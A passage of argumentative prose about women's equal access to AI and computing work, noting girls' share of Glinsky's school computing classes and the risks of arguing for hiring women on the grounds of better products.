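A woman who is good at AI work should have the same chance of doing it as a man, even if mixed teams build no better systems, because the work is influential and often well paid. For the same reason, it is good news that girls make up a third of the computing classes Glinsky now teaches at secondary school, whereas he recalls only three women in a university class of more than 30.

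Campaigners take a risk when they argue for hiring women on the grounds that it leads to better products. An employer could read the experiment with programmers and conclude that there is no reason to recruit women. The argument also gives women the extra duty of detecting bias, while nobody asks men to justify their place on the team in this way. Luis avoids the problem in her essay because she doesn't promise that women's software will be fairer.
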